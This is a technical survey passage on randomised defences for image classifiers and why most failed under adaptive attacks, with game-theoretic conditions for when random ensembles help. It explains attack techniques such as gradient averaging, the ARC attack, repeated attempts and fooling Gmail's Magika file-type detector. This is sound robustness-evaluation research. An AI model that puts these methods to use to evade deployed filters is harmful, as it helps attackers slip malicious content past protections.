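*Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2019) replaces every weight with a normal distribution. Training learns a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of values to store. Each prediction draws a new set of weights and runs the network once. In the version that learns the variances by gradient descent, the work of computing gradients during training also doubles.

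Khan and colleagues found that the variances shrink as training proceeds, which removes much of the protection. They therefore keep each variance between a minimum and a maximum. A higher range makes the network harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered inputs. They report strong robustness with little loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, but they tested against fairly weak attacks: the one-step gradient attack, DeepFool (which seeks the smallest successful change), and a search that alters a few pixels without using gradients.

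Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, randomise a single early layer. For each prediction, they draw weights

$$W=\mu+\sigma\,\delta,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

and multiply the layer's input by them, value by value. Training adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alongside the rest of the network, using PGD examples built with one draw and classified with another. The cost at the moment of use is a set of random numbers and one extra multiplication per value.

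As in the work of Khan and colleagues, $\sigma$ fell almost to zero when nothing kept it large. Ma and colleagues derive a lower limit on the sum of the $\sigma$ values, intended to make gradients from two draws point in different directions, and an upper limit, intended to keep predictions stable. On CIFAR-10, raising the sum from 1 to 1,024 increased robust accuracy from 54.6% to 67.7% without lowering clean accuracy. Above the upper limit of roughly 2,400, both accuracies fell. The limits come with probability statements about the similarity of gradients and outputs between draws, but these do not bound the error under attack. For the lower limit, the guaranteed probability of dissimilar gradients is less than one half.

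The reported gains for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, are large:

| Test | Adversarial training alone (%) | With random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| One-step attack | 56.7 | 66.5 |
| 20-step PGD | 52.2 | 69.5 |
| AutoAttack | 47.7 | 73.6 |

The ordinary network's accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, as expected, but the randomised network's accuracy rises, which is suspicious. On ImageNet, too, the randomised network was more accurate after 50 steps of PGD (60.2%) than after 10 (59.3%). In Ma and colleagues' test procedure, the attacker draws one set of random weights, keeps it for every PGD step and then faces a different set. The extra steps therefore optimise the attack against weights the network no longer uses, which would explain the pattern. A white-box attacker who knows $\mu$ and $\sigma$ could average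 over many draws instead.

### Sub-networks and skipped blocks

Dropout chooses a random sub-network for each prediction. If it can switch off any of a layer's 256 units, there are $2^{256}$ possible sub-networks, all drawn from the same set of weights. Hierarchical random switching, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2019, uses far fewer sub-networks but trains them more independently. It divides a network into blocks and trains several versions of each block, called channels, with different weights. For each prediction, the method picks one channel at random in every block and passes its output to the next block.

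The number of channels determines the amount of randomness. With two blocks of 30 channels, there are 900 possible paths, and two random paths share a channel only about 7% of the time. Each prediction takes as much computation as in the original network, but the network takes up 30 times as much storage. Training proceeds one block at a time. After the first block's channels are trained, their weights stay fixed while the second block's channels learn to work with all of them.

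PGD attacks failed 29.2% of the time on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, 61.0% with switching and 10 channels per block, and 69.7% with switching and 30 channels. Wang and colleagues calculated that switching raised the failure rate by about 35 percentage points for each point of clean accuracy lost, while adversarial training raised it by about 7. This comparison assumes that PGD works equally well against both defences, but varying gradients hinder it only against the switching network. Wang and colleagues also ran two further attacks that allowed for the randomness, and report that switching withstood both.

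Skipping blocks at random produces many sub-networks with less computation, and it suits very deep networks especially well. Because a residual block adds a correction to its input, the network can skip the block and pass the input on unchanged. Researchers first used this in a training method called stochastic depth, which restores every block after training. A defence would keep skipping blocks during use. The probability of skipping a block sets the amount of randomness, and each skipped block saves the computation it would have needed. Accuracy on clean inputs will probably fall unless the network was also trained with blocks missing.

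A residual network with $L$ optional blocks contains $2^L$ sub-networks, because each block can be either run or skipped. With 50 blocks, that is about $10^{15}$ sub-networks. But if the network skips each block with probability 0.1, a typical draw runs 45 blocks, and two draws share about 40. Doubling the depth to 100 blocks raises the number of sub-networks to about $10^{30}$, yet two draws still share about 90% of the blocks they run. Skipping half the blocks reduces this overlap to 50%, but puts clean accuracy at greater risk.

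The results on dropout and switching suggest that sub-networks with shared weights tend to share weaknesses, though they need not, since a block may respond differently when an earlier one is missing. Under the same PGD attacks, sub-networks cut from one set of weights gave almost no protection, while separately trained channels gave much more. An attacker can also turn off the randomness and attack the complete network, which is a reasonable stand-in for all its sub-networks, but random switching has no complete network to attack.

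### Normalisation layers and numerical precision

A defence can keep several normalisation layers at each point in a network and pick one of them at random for every prediction. More alternatives give more randomness. Two alternatives at each of 30 points give about a billion combinations, all using the same convolutions. Ma and colleagues, two of whom had helped to propose this method in 2022, list its results for a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The randomised network had 63.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 67.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.1% and 52.2% for ordinary adversarial training. AutoAttack, supposedly the stronger attack, again did less damage to the randomised network than PGD.

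Numerical precision is the number of bits a network uses for each weight and activation. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256, so changing the precision changes the rounding errors throughout the network. In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) draw a precision at random from a fixed set for each prediction and run the network once with all weights and activations rounded to it. During adversarial training, they also draw a new precision for every batch, and they keep separate normalisation statistics for each precision.

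Fu and colleagues found that attacks built at one precision were less successful at another, even when the two precisions were close. They suggest that the difference in rounding hides the perturbation. They report that robust accuracy improved by up to 24.48%, and that energy use fell because low-precision arithmetic takes less work. The highest energy efficiency they report, up to 7.58 times that of earlier variable-precision hardware, depends on a chip they designed for this method.

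In Ma and colleagues' less favourable comparison, a closely related random-precision method had 52.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, about three points below ordinary adversarial training, although it was about three points ahead on ImageNet. The small set of precisions is also a weakness, because an attacker can average the gradient over all dozen of them instead of sampling. In Fu and colleagues' own tests, a network running at a low precision was markedly easier to fool when the attacker used the same precision.

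### Swapping whole networks over time

Moving-target defence, an idea from computer security, changes the entire network. The operator trains a pool of networks, answers requests with one of them for a while and then swaps in another. The size of the pool and the time between swaps set the amount of randomness. Each prediction takes one run of one network, but the operator must train and store the whole pool. Clean accuracy is the average over the pool, so a weak network added for variety lowers it.

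The classifier is fixed between swaps, so an attacker who can submit test images may work out which network is in use and attack it until the next swap. Swapping for every request prevents this and makes the defence a randomised ensemble. The operator can also regularly replace the pool with new networks trained in secret. This may slow down an attacker who has only seen the old networks' answers, but it adds no protection against a white-box attacker, who by definition knows the new weights too.

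The benefit of swapping networks again depends on how much their weak spots overlap. Wang and colleagues found that separately trained networks have different weak spots, which favours swapping. However, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, point out that independently trained networks often make similar predictions, and that adversarial perturbations carry over between similar networks. They therefore train the networks in an ensemble together, using dropout to steer each one towards different features.

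### Randomness in training only

Wu and colleagues apply random dropout while training the ensemble, then average its members' outputs to make a prediction. Unlike a randomised classifier, the trained ensemble is a fixed function, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient. Any robustness must come from the trained weights, since no randomness remains at prediction time to disrupt an attack.

In August 2026, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, in *Faults That Fortify*, described a way to get training noise from the hardware itself. They lowered the supply voltage of a graphics processor (GPU), which makes its circuits slower and causes occasional errors in arithmetic. The steps are simple:

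1. Find the lowest voltage at which training still finishes reliably.
2. Train the network at that voltage from start to finish.
3. Return the GPU to its normal voltage before using the network.

The voltage sets the amount of noise. Omidi and colleagues multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times and found that nearly all the errors affected the least significant digits. Training still reached full clean accuracy. They lowered the voltage from 1.031 volts to between 0.806 and 0.837, which reduced power use by 34% to 39%.

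The tests covered three small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using PGD with 100 steps and a range of attack budgets. Networks trained at low voltage were more robust than matched networks trained at normal voltage, both with and without adversarial training. These networks make no random draws during use, so PGD attacks the same function at every step. This removes one of the main reasons to distrust results on randomised classifiers. PGD could still have failed for other reasons, and the tests did not include a gradient-free attack.

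Earlier defences used low voltage during prediction instead, so that the resulting errors would disrupt the attack, although researchers mostly simulated these errors in software. This would probably achieve little on the GPU that Omidi and colleagues tested, because lowering the voltage during use barely changed a trained network's accuracy. Individual errors were too small to change a label and mattered only when they accumulated over many training steps.

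The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks. Omidi and colleagues suggest that its many nonlinear and pooling stages absorb small errors before they reach the output. The three networks differ in much more than depth, so this is only weak evidence that noise from low voltage would help very deep networks less.

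## Why many randomised defences failed when retested

With most randomised defences, PGD attacks a different function at every step. This can make the attack miss a harmful change well within the budget, so the defence looks more robust than it is.

### One draw gives a poor direction

A gradient from a single draw combines a part that all configurations share with a random part that doesn't help against the next draw. Suppose that for a typical pixel value the random part is ten times as large as the shared part and follows a normal distribution. The sign of a one-draw gradient is then right for about 54% of the values. Right and wrong moves mostly cancel, so to first order a one-step attack achieves only 8% of the shift it would with all signs correct. Averaging 100 draws makes the two parts equal in size, so the signs are right for 84% of the values and the attack achieves 68% of the full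 shift.

An attack that takes many small steps, with a fresh random draw at each, also does some of this averaging. An attack that takes a few large steps does not, and neither does one that reuses the same draws throughout, because its perturbation is fitted to those draws.

### Retests with averaged gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. All nine were reported to be robust to white-box attackers, but none had certificates. Seven seemed robust because ordinary attacks could not use their gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

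Random resizing and padding was one of the six. Xie and colleagues had tested it with an attack that used 21 fixed patterns, and accuracy was 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues cut this to zero by sampling new patterns at each step and averaging the gradients. Their criterion for success was strict, since an attack counted only if it produced one particular wrong label and the network then mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. They also used a smaller perturbation budget, about 8/255 compared with 10/255 in the original test.

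Accuracy under stochastic activation pruning also fell to zero at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. At roughly half that budget it was 9%, where Dhillon and colleagues had reported 76.7%. Athalye and colleagues ran their own version of the defence, so the two figures come from different networks. Their attack averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divides by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode.

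A third paper had proposed five ways to transform an image before classifying it, including dropping random pixels and filling them in again. The best had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the attackers applied them as normal but computed the gradient as if they left the image unchanged. Together with averaging, this reduced accuracy to zero at the same budget.

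By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence tested it against attacks designed for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found all of them weaker than originally reported. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. The randomised defences among them show how an attack can use averaging and still fail.

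Mixup Inference blends the input with 15 randomly chosen images that have other labels, then averages the network's scores over the blends. The original evaluation averaged the perturbations from several complete attacks. If each attack follows poor gradients, the average of their perturbations is likely to be poor too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network without blending scored 42.5%, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from the network's adversarial training.

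Another defence tried to detect attacks by comparing an image's scores with those of noisy copies and rejecting the image if they differed too much. It caught 71.4% of attacks in the original test, which had included averaged gradients. PGD pushes the wrong label's score unusually high, and the detector picked that up however many draws the attacker averaged. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attack aim to reproduce the scores of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17% in the simpler version of the defence. When they also averaged over the noise, it fell to zero, below the detector's false-alarm rate on unaltered images.

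| Defence | Measure | Originally reported (%) | Retested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Accuracy, ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Accuracy, CIFAR-10, about 4/255 | 76.7 | 9 |
| Image transformations, some random | Accuracy, ImageNet | Over 60 | 0 |
| Mixup Inference | Accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | About 57 | 43.9 |
| Noise-based detector | Attacks detected, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 0 |

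Tramèr and colleagues also retested a classifier that draws random internal codes for each label and measures how well they reconstruct the image. Standard attacks had largely failed against it. Its score combined four terms, but only one differed much between labels. Attacking that term alone, with 100 random codes per label instead of the usual ten, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

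### When the average itself is misleading

These failures suggest a simple rule for evaluators, which is to average the gradient over enough draws. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, followed it as well as anyone could. Their defence, boosted adversarial training, draws on a theorem that favours random mixtures of classifiers. It has three steps:

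1. Train one network adversarially.
2. Attack that network, and train a second one in the ordinary way on the attacked images.
3. For each prediction, use the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

With only two networks and known probabilities, the attacker can compute the average exactly, without sampling error. Under 100 steps of such an attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was only slightly lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83.

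Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, used linear classifiers to explain why this result was unreliable. In a version with round numbers, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 moves an image by distances $u$ and $v$ in two perpendicular directions. Network A labels the image correctly while $0.8-u$ is positive, and network B does so while $0.8-v$ is positive. The defence picks each network with probability 1/2.

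Moving the full distance along $u$ takes A's score to −0.2. This fools A but doesn't affect B, so expected accuracy drops to 50%. The averaged gradient points halfway between the two directions, towards the boundary of an average classifier that the defence never uses. A move of length 1 along it covers only 0.71 in each direction, so both scores stay positive, at about 0.09, and the accuracy measured under this attack is 100%.

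Running the attack for longer does not help, because the average loss is highest at the halfway point. With the usual logistic loss, the average is 0.65 there and only 0.58 at the change that fools A, because two near misses produce more total loss than one success. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same pattern in a real ensemble of ResNet-20 networks. Adding a random start to the averaged attack raised measured accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten restarts left it at 63.0%, although more searching should make an attack stronger and so lower accuracy.

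Their alternative, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), attacks the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most often. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adds a step towards it to the perturbation. It keeps the new perturbation only if expected accuracy does not rise, whereas the averaged attack relies on the loss. For linear classifiers with two labels, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every network classifies the original input correctly, ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists. That perturbation may not be the most harmful one, and the proof does not extend to deep networks.

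They rebuilt boosted adversarial training with five network designs on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2. "Single" is the accuracy of the adversarially trained first network alone under PGD attack.

| Network | Single, ℓ∞ | Ensemble, averaged attack, ℓ∞ | Ensemble, ARC, ℓ∞ | Single, ℓ2 | Ensemble, averaged attack, ℓ2 | Ensemble, ARC, ℓ2 |
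|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 65.9 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 63.0 |

In every row, the ensemble is more robust than the single network under the averaged attack but 3 to 7 percentage points less robust under ARC. The same happened on ImageNet at 4/255, where the single network's robustness was 24.3% and the ensemble's was 35.9% under the averaged attack but 19.5% under ARC. The single network was tested with PGD rather than ARC, which could have favoured it. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC throughout and varied the probability of using each network, robustness was always highest when the defence never used the second one.

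Simple arithmetic could have revealed the problem without a new attack. These ensembles use the first network for about 90% of predictions. Suppose an attacker targets only that network and the second labels every attacked image correctly. For ResNet-20, the ensemble's expected accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%. The averaged attack left accuracy at 61.1%, so it was weaker than an attack on the first network alone. The original result also fails this check, by a small margin. If the first network was as vulnerable as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, attacking it alone would have left accuracy of at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.54, compared with the reported 0.55.

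Networks are often tested for shared weak spots by checking whether perturbations made for one fool another. Low transfer in this test is poor evidence that a randomised ensemble of the networks is robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that trains networks to be vulnerable in different ways. Each was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for the others, but a randomised ensemble of the three had 43.4% accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC. For most images, there was a change that fooled several of the networks at once.

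### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one unlucky draw. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

A defence that classifies that image correctly 80% of the time therefore withstands ten tries only 11% of the time. This attack needs no gradient, and the attacker only has to see whether each try worked.

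*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. On CIFAR-10, the fixed version's accuracy stayed level as the attacker made more attempts, while the random version's accuracy fell below it, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. Fixing the noise removes the attacker's chance to try again with new noise, but any image misclassified under the fixed noise stays misclassified.

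Some classifiers make errors even without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the classifier with random internal codes mislabelled unaltered handwritten digits 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, submitting an unaltered image ten times has a 40% to 65% chance of producing at least one error.

Whether repeated attempts matter depends on the use. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter needs only one success. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) studies expected error, which corresponds to long-run average performance. Expected error and the chance that any attempt succeeds are both legitimate measures, but a defence that does well on the first can still do badly on the second. A defender could tie the random draw to the image, so that an identical copy always gets the same answer, but an attacker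 could then get a new draw by slightly altering one pixel.

Lucas and colleagues also used fixed noise to find out where the robustness of three randomised defences came from. For smoothing with more than about five copies, and for a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, the fixed and random versions did about equally well under PGD. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with an image-generating model. It had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and alternating between three matched the fresh-noise result.

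Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step. The other 21 points are doubtful, because an attacker could easily average over three known noise patterns. Much of that gain may come from using an attack that works poorly when the noise changes.

### Retrained copies

Moving-target defences work only if perturbations made for one network tend to fail on the next. A recent study of a system in commercial use measured this for retrained copies, though with files instead of images.

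*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used it to send each attachment to the right malware scanner, so an attacker who fooled it could direct a file to the wrong one. Attackers with direct access to the network could fool it 90% of the time by changing ten bytes. When they could only use a copy retrained from a different random start, 35% of their altered files still fooled the original.

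Retraining blocked most of these attacks at first, but the attackers could train more copies and look for changes that fooled all of them. As they added copies, their success rate approached that of direct access. They never needed the weights of the network they were attacking, so keeping a pool of retrained networks secret would not be enough protection.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one value for each weight. Training narrows this distribution, called the posterior, to the weights that fit the data. To label an image, the network usually draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions.

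Carbone, Wicker and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that, under idealised conditions, the loss gradient averaged over the posterior is zero. The conditions are an extremely wide network, unlimited training data that the network fits perfectly, and images that lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. The loss is as low as it can be everywhere on the surface, so it has no slope along it. In directions that leave the surface, the data do not constrain the network. For every set of weights whose loss rises in such a direction, an equally probable set has a loss that falls, so the slopes cancel in the average. Their experiments with two sets of small greyscale images agreed with the theorem.

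The theorem rules out only one kind of search from one kind of starting point, so harmful changes may still exist. For example, a score of $1-x^2$ has zero slope at $x=0$ but turns negative once $x$ passes 1. PGD also normally starts from a random point near the image, and the theorem does not apply there because that point will generally lie off the surface. ARC exploits the same cancellation in ensembles, where an averaged gradient can vanish or mislead while the individual networks remain easy to fool. Real Bayesian networks also have limited width and data, and only approximate the posterior.

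Later tests contradicted the claim of robustness. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues attacked networks trained with several leading approximations and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the posterior more faithfully. Fairly simple attacks succeeded against all of them and also defeated schemes that use a Bayesian network's uncertainty to detect altered images. Feng and colleagues traced earlier reports of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors.

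### What a sound evaluation reports

A claim of robustness should state the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows the probabilities used for the random draws. It should not rely on a limit to the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one.

For a randomised defence, evaluators should also report how many random draws they used to compute each gradient, and increase that number until accuracy stops falling. If the defence chooses among a few networks, they should attack each one separately as well as together, and judge every perturbation by the errors it causes across the ensemble. They should also run equally strong attacks on the same network with the randomness removed or fixed, to show how much the defence adds. Mixup Inference scored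 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points more than the undefended network's 42.5%.

How an evaluation counts successful attacks matters just as much. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image in one draw out of five. That image counts as 80% correct in the average accuracy. If an attack succeeds when any of ten draws is mislabelled, it fails on this image 11% of the time. If all ten must be mislabelled, as in the strict test of random resizing, it almost always fails. An evaluation should therefore report the average accuracy, the result after a stated number of attempts and the error rate on unaltered images.

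Some results are warning signs in themselves. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with it.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.

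Random weight sampling shows a similar symptom, since it did better under stronger attacks in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Its 73.6% on CIFAR-10 should not count as robust accuracy until it holds up under an attack that averages over the weights.

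## When choosing at random among several networks lowers the error

Many randomised defences failed because their configurations shared weaknesses that the original tests had missed. Randomness can still help, and theorems give the exact conditions under which choosing one of a few fixed networks at random for each prediction lowers adversarial risk.

### Inputs where no single change fools both networks

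Choosing between two networks by a fair coin toss helps most on inputs where the attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same change. On these inputs, it lowers the expected error from 1 to 0.5.

The game of matching pennies has the same structure. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, but a player who tosses the coin loses only half the time. In their 2023 analysis of randomised classifiers, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call an input with this structure a matching-pennies input.

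They also proved an exact formula for the risk of a randomised ensemble. At each input, add up the probabilities of all the networks that an attacker could fool there, allowing a different change for each. Then subtract the largest total probability that a single change can fool. Suppose the defence draws networks A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The attacker can fool each of them, and one change fools both A and B, but no change fools C together with another network. The total is 1, the best single change covers 0.7, and the difference is 0.3. With $\pi(x,y)$ for this difference, $r_i$ for the adversarial risk of network $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for its probability,

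$$R_{\text{adv}}(m)=\sum_i \alpha_i r_i-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The risk of a randomised ensemble is therefore never higher than the weighted average of its members' risks. The ensemble beats its best member only if the average of $\pi$ over the data is greater than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

The difference $\pi$ is zero for classifiers with parallel boundaries, because any change that crosses the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a single data point surrounded by infinitely many linear classifiers. Each fails only if the attacker moves the point the full allowed distance in a direction unique to that classifier. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but choosing among them at random has a risk of 0, because any one change fools a vanishing share of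 them.

### The attacker and the classifier as players in a game

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gave an early argument for randomising, based on game theory. It proved that no pure Nash equilibrium exists, meaning no pair of a fixed classifier and a fixed attack in which neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. So for any fixed classifier, a different classifier would do better against the attack that works best on the first.

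The proof assumes two labels, data that can fall anywhere in the input space, and an attacker whose score is the error rate minus a penalty for changing inputs. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplied by either the share of inputs changed or the average size of the changes. Without the penalty, the result can fail. For example, if each label's data form a bell curve on a line, the attacker can push all the points towards the boundary between the two curves. The best boundary stays where it was, so the game is in equilibrium.

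A second theorem shows how to improve on any fixed classifier $h_1$ by randomly choosing between it and $h_2$, the best classifier for data altered by the best attack on $h_1$. If the penalty depends on the share of inputs changed, using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise gives a lower penalised risk than $h_1$ alone, for every $\alpha$ between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1.

This result depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose $\lambda=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$. Changing an image so that it fools only $h_1$ now gains the attacker 0.8 instead of 1. Changing one so that it fools only $h_2$ would gain 0.2, which is less than the penalty of 0.3, so the attacker leaves that image alone. The defender therefore benefits from $h_2$ without facing attacks that fool only $h_2$. The range of useful probabilities shrinks as the penalty does. With $\lambda=0.01$, the theorem requires $\alpha$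 to exceed 0.99, and with no penalty it covers no mixture.

The usual attacker is not penalised for changes within the budget, so this theorem gives little support to randomised defences in that setting. Pinot and colleagues built a defence on the theorem, called boosted adversarial training, but it lost its apparent advantage when others retested it.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the game has the same value whether the defender first commits to a randomised classifier and the attacker replies, or the attacker first commits to a way of altering the data and the defender replies. Neither side therefore loses anything by revealing its probabilities first, as long as its draws stay secret.

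Approximate equilibria therefore always exist. For any tolerance, some randomised classifier has a risk within that tolerance of the best achievable. An exact equilibrium exists under further conditions, mainly that the set of classifiers is compact (roughly, bounded and containing its own limits). Any finite set of networks has an exact equilibrium. The theorem also requires a bounded loss with a mild continuity property, which the error rate of an ordinary neural network satisfies.

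The theorem establishes that a best value exists for randomised classifiers, but not that it is lower than the best fixed classifier's. One of Meunier and colleagues' examples illustrates the difference. Half the data lie at 0 on a line and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −0.5, and another only to the right of 0.5.

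Each classifier alone has a risk of 1. The attacker can move points at −1 and 1 to the middle, where both classifiers answer −1, and can move points at 0 to whichever side the classifier gets wrong. If the defence picks one of the two classifiers with equal probability, the attack on the points at 0 works only half the time, and the risk falls to 3/4. But a fixed classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 does better, with a risk of 1/2, because it is wrong on only half the data.

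### The exact condition for two networks

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, solved the case of two networks completely. Let network 1 have probability $\alpha$. Every input then falls into one of five groups, where making no change also counts as an attack if the network is already wrong:

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Expected error |
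|---|---|---|
| Fool either network, but not both with one change | $p$ | $\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ |
| Fool both with one change | $c$ | 1 |
| Fool only network 1 | $a$ | $\alpha$ |
| Fool only network 2 | $b$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

The networks' own risks are $r_1=p+c+a$ and $r_2=p+c+b$. The risk of the ensemble is

$$R(\alpha)=p\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+c+a\alpha+b(1-\alpha).$$

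As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the graph of this function is straight except for one upward bend at 1/2. The lowest value therefore occurs at 0, 1/2 or 1. At 1/2 it equals

$$R\big(\tfrac12\big)=\frac{r_1+r_2-p}{2},$$

which is lower than both $r_1$ and $r_2$ exactly when $p>|r_1-r_2|$. Mixing helps only if matching-pennies inputs are more common than the difference between the two risks.

For example, suppose two networks have risks of 0.50 and 0.54, and 20% of inputs are matching-pennies inputs. Mixing helps because the difference in risk, 0.04, is less than 0.20. Choosing each network half the time gives the lowest risk, (0.50 + 0.54 − 0.20)/2 = 0.42, which raises robust accuracy from the better network's 50% to 58%. Using the better network 80% of the time would give a risk of 0.468. If only 3% of inputs were matching-pennies inputs, choosing each network half the time would give a risk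 of 0.505, slightly worse than using the better network alone.

The theorem means that a defender never has reason to prefer an unequal split, even if one network is clearly more robust, because either a fair draw or a single network does at least as well. Tests of boosted adversarial training had found a single best split of about 0.9 to 0.1. This cannot happen with true risks, so the result suggested that the attack was too weak.

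A completely vulnerable second network ($r_2=1$) is almost never useful. Mixing helps only when $p>1-r_1$, but $p$ cannot exceed $r_1$, since an attacker can fool network 1 on every matching-pennies input. Both conditions can hold only if $r_1$ is above 0.5, so a network with a risk of 0.5 or less is always better alone. If its risk is above 0.5, adding the second network can help in principle, but the ensemble's risk cannot fall below 0.5.

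Boosted adversarial training has this problem because its second network is trained in the ordinary way and, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, has a risk of 1. If its first network was about as robust as a network trained with adversarial training alone (42%), no combination of the two could exceed 50% robust accuracy, which is below the reported 55%.

### More than two networks

With $M$ networks, sorted so that $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_M$, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that every choice of probabilities satisfies

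$$\min_{k}\frac{r_k}{k}\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;r_M.$$

The upper limit holds because an ensemble is never worse than its members' weighted average, so a random draw cannot do worse than the least robust member.

Fixed ensembles that average their members' scores have no such protection. Suppose that on half of the images an attack makes network A badly wrong, with a margin of −5, but leaves network B barely right, with a margin of 0.1, and that the reverse happens on the other half. Each network then has a risk of 0.5. The averaged scores are wrong on every image, so the ensemble has a risk of 1, while picking one of the two networks with equal probability would keep the risk at 0.5.

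The lower limit is the risk in the best case for the defender. In this case, no change to an input fools two networks at once, and an attacker who can fool one network on an input can also fool every less robust network on it. Drawing equally among the $k$ most robust networks then gives a risk of $r_k/k$. For networks with risks of 0.50, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.90, $r_k/k$ is 0.50, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.225, so the limit is 0.20 and adding the fourth network does not lower it.

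This gives a rule of thumb for training. A new network can improve the limit only if its risk is not too much higher than that of the networks already in the ensemble. The second network's risk may be up to twice the first's, but the fifth's may be at most 1.25 times the fourth's.

With three or more networks, the best probabilities can be unequal. Suppose that on half of the inputs the attacker can fool either network 1 alone or networks 2 and 3 together. On the other half, the attacker can fool either network 2 alone or network 3 alone. With equal probabilities, the errors on the two halves are 2/3 and 1/3, which average to a risk of 0.5. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the errors are 1/2 and 1/4, and the risk falls to 0.375.

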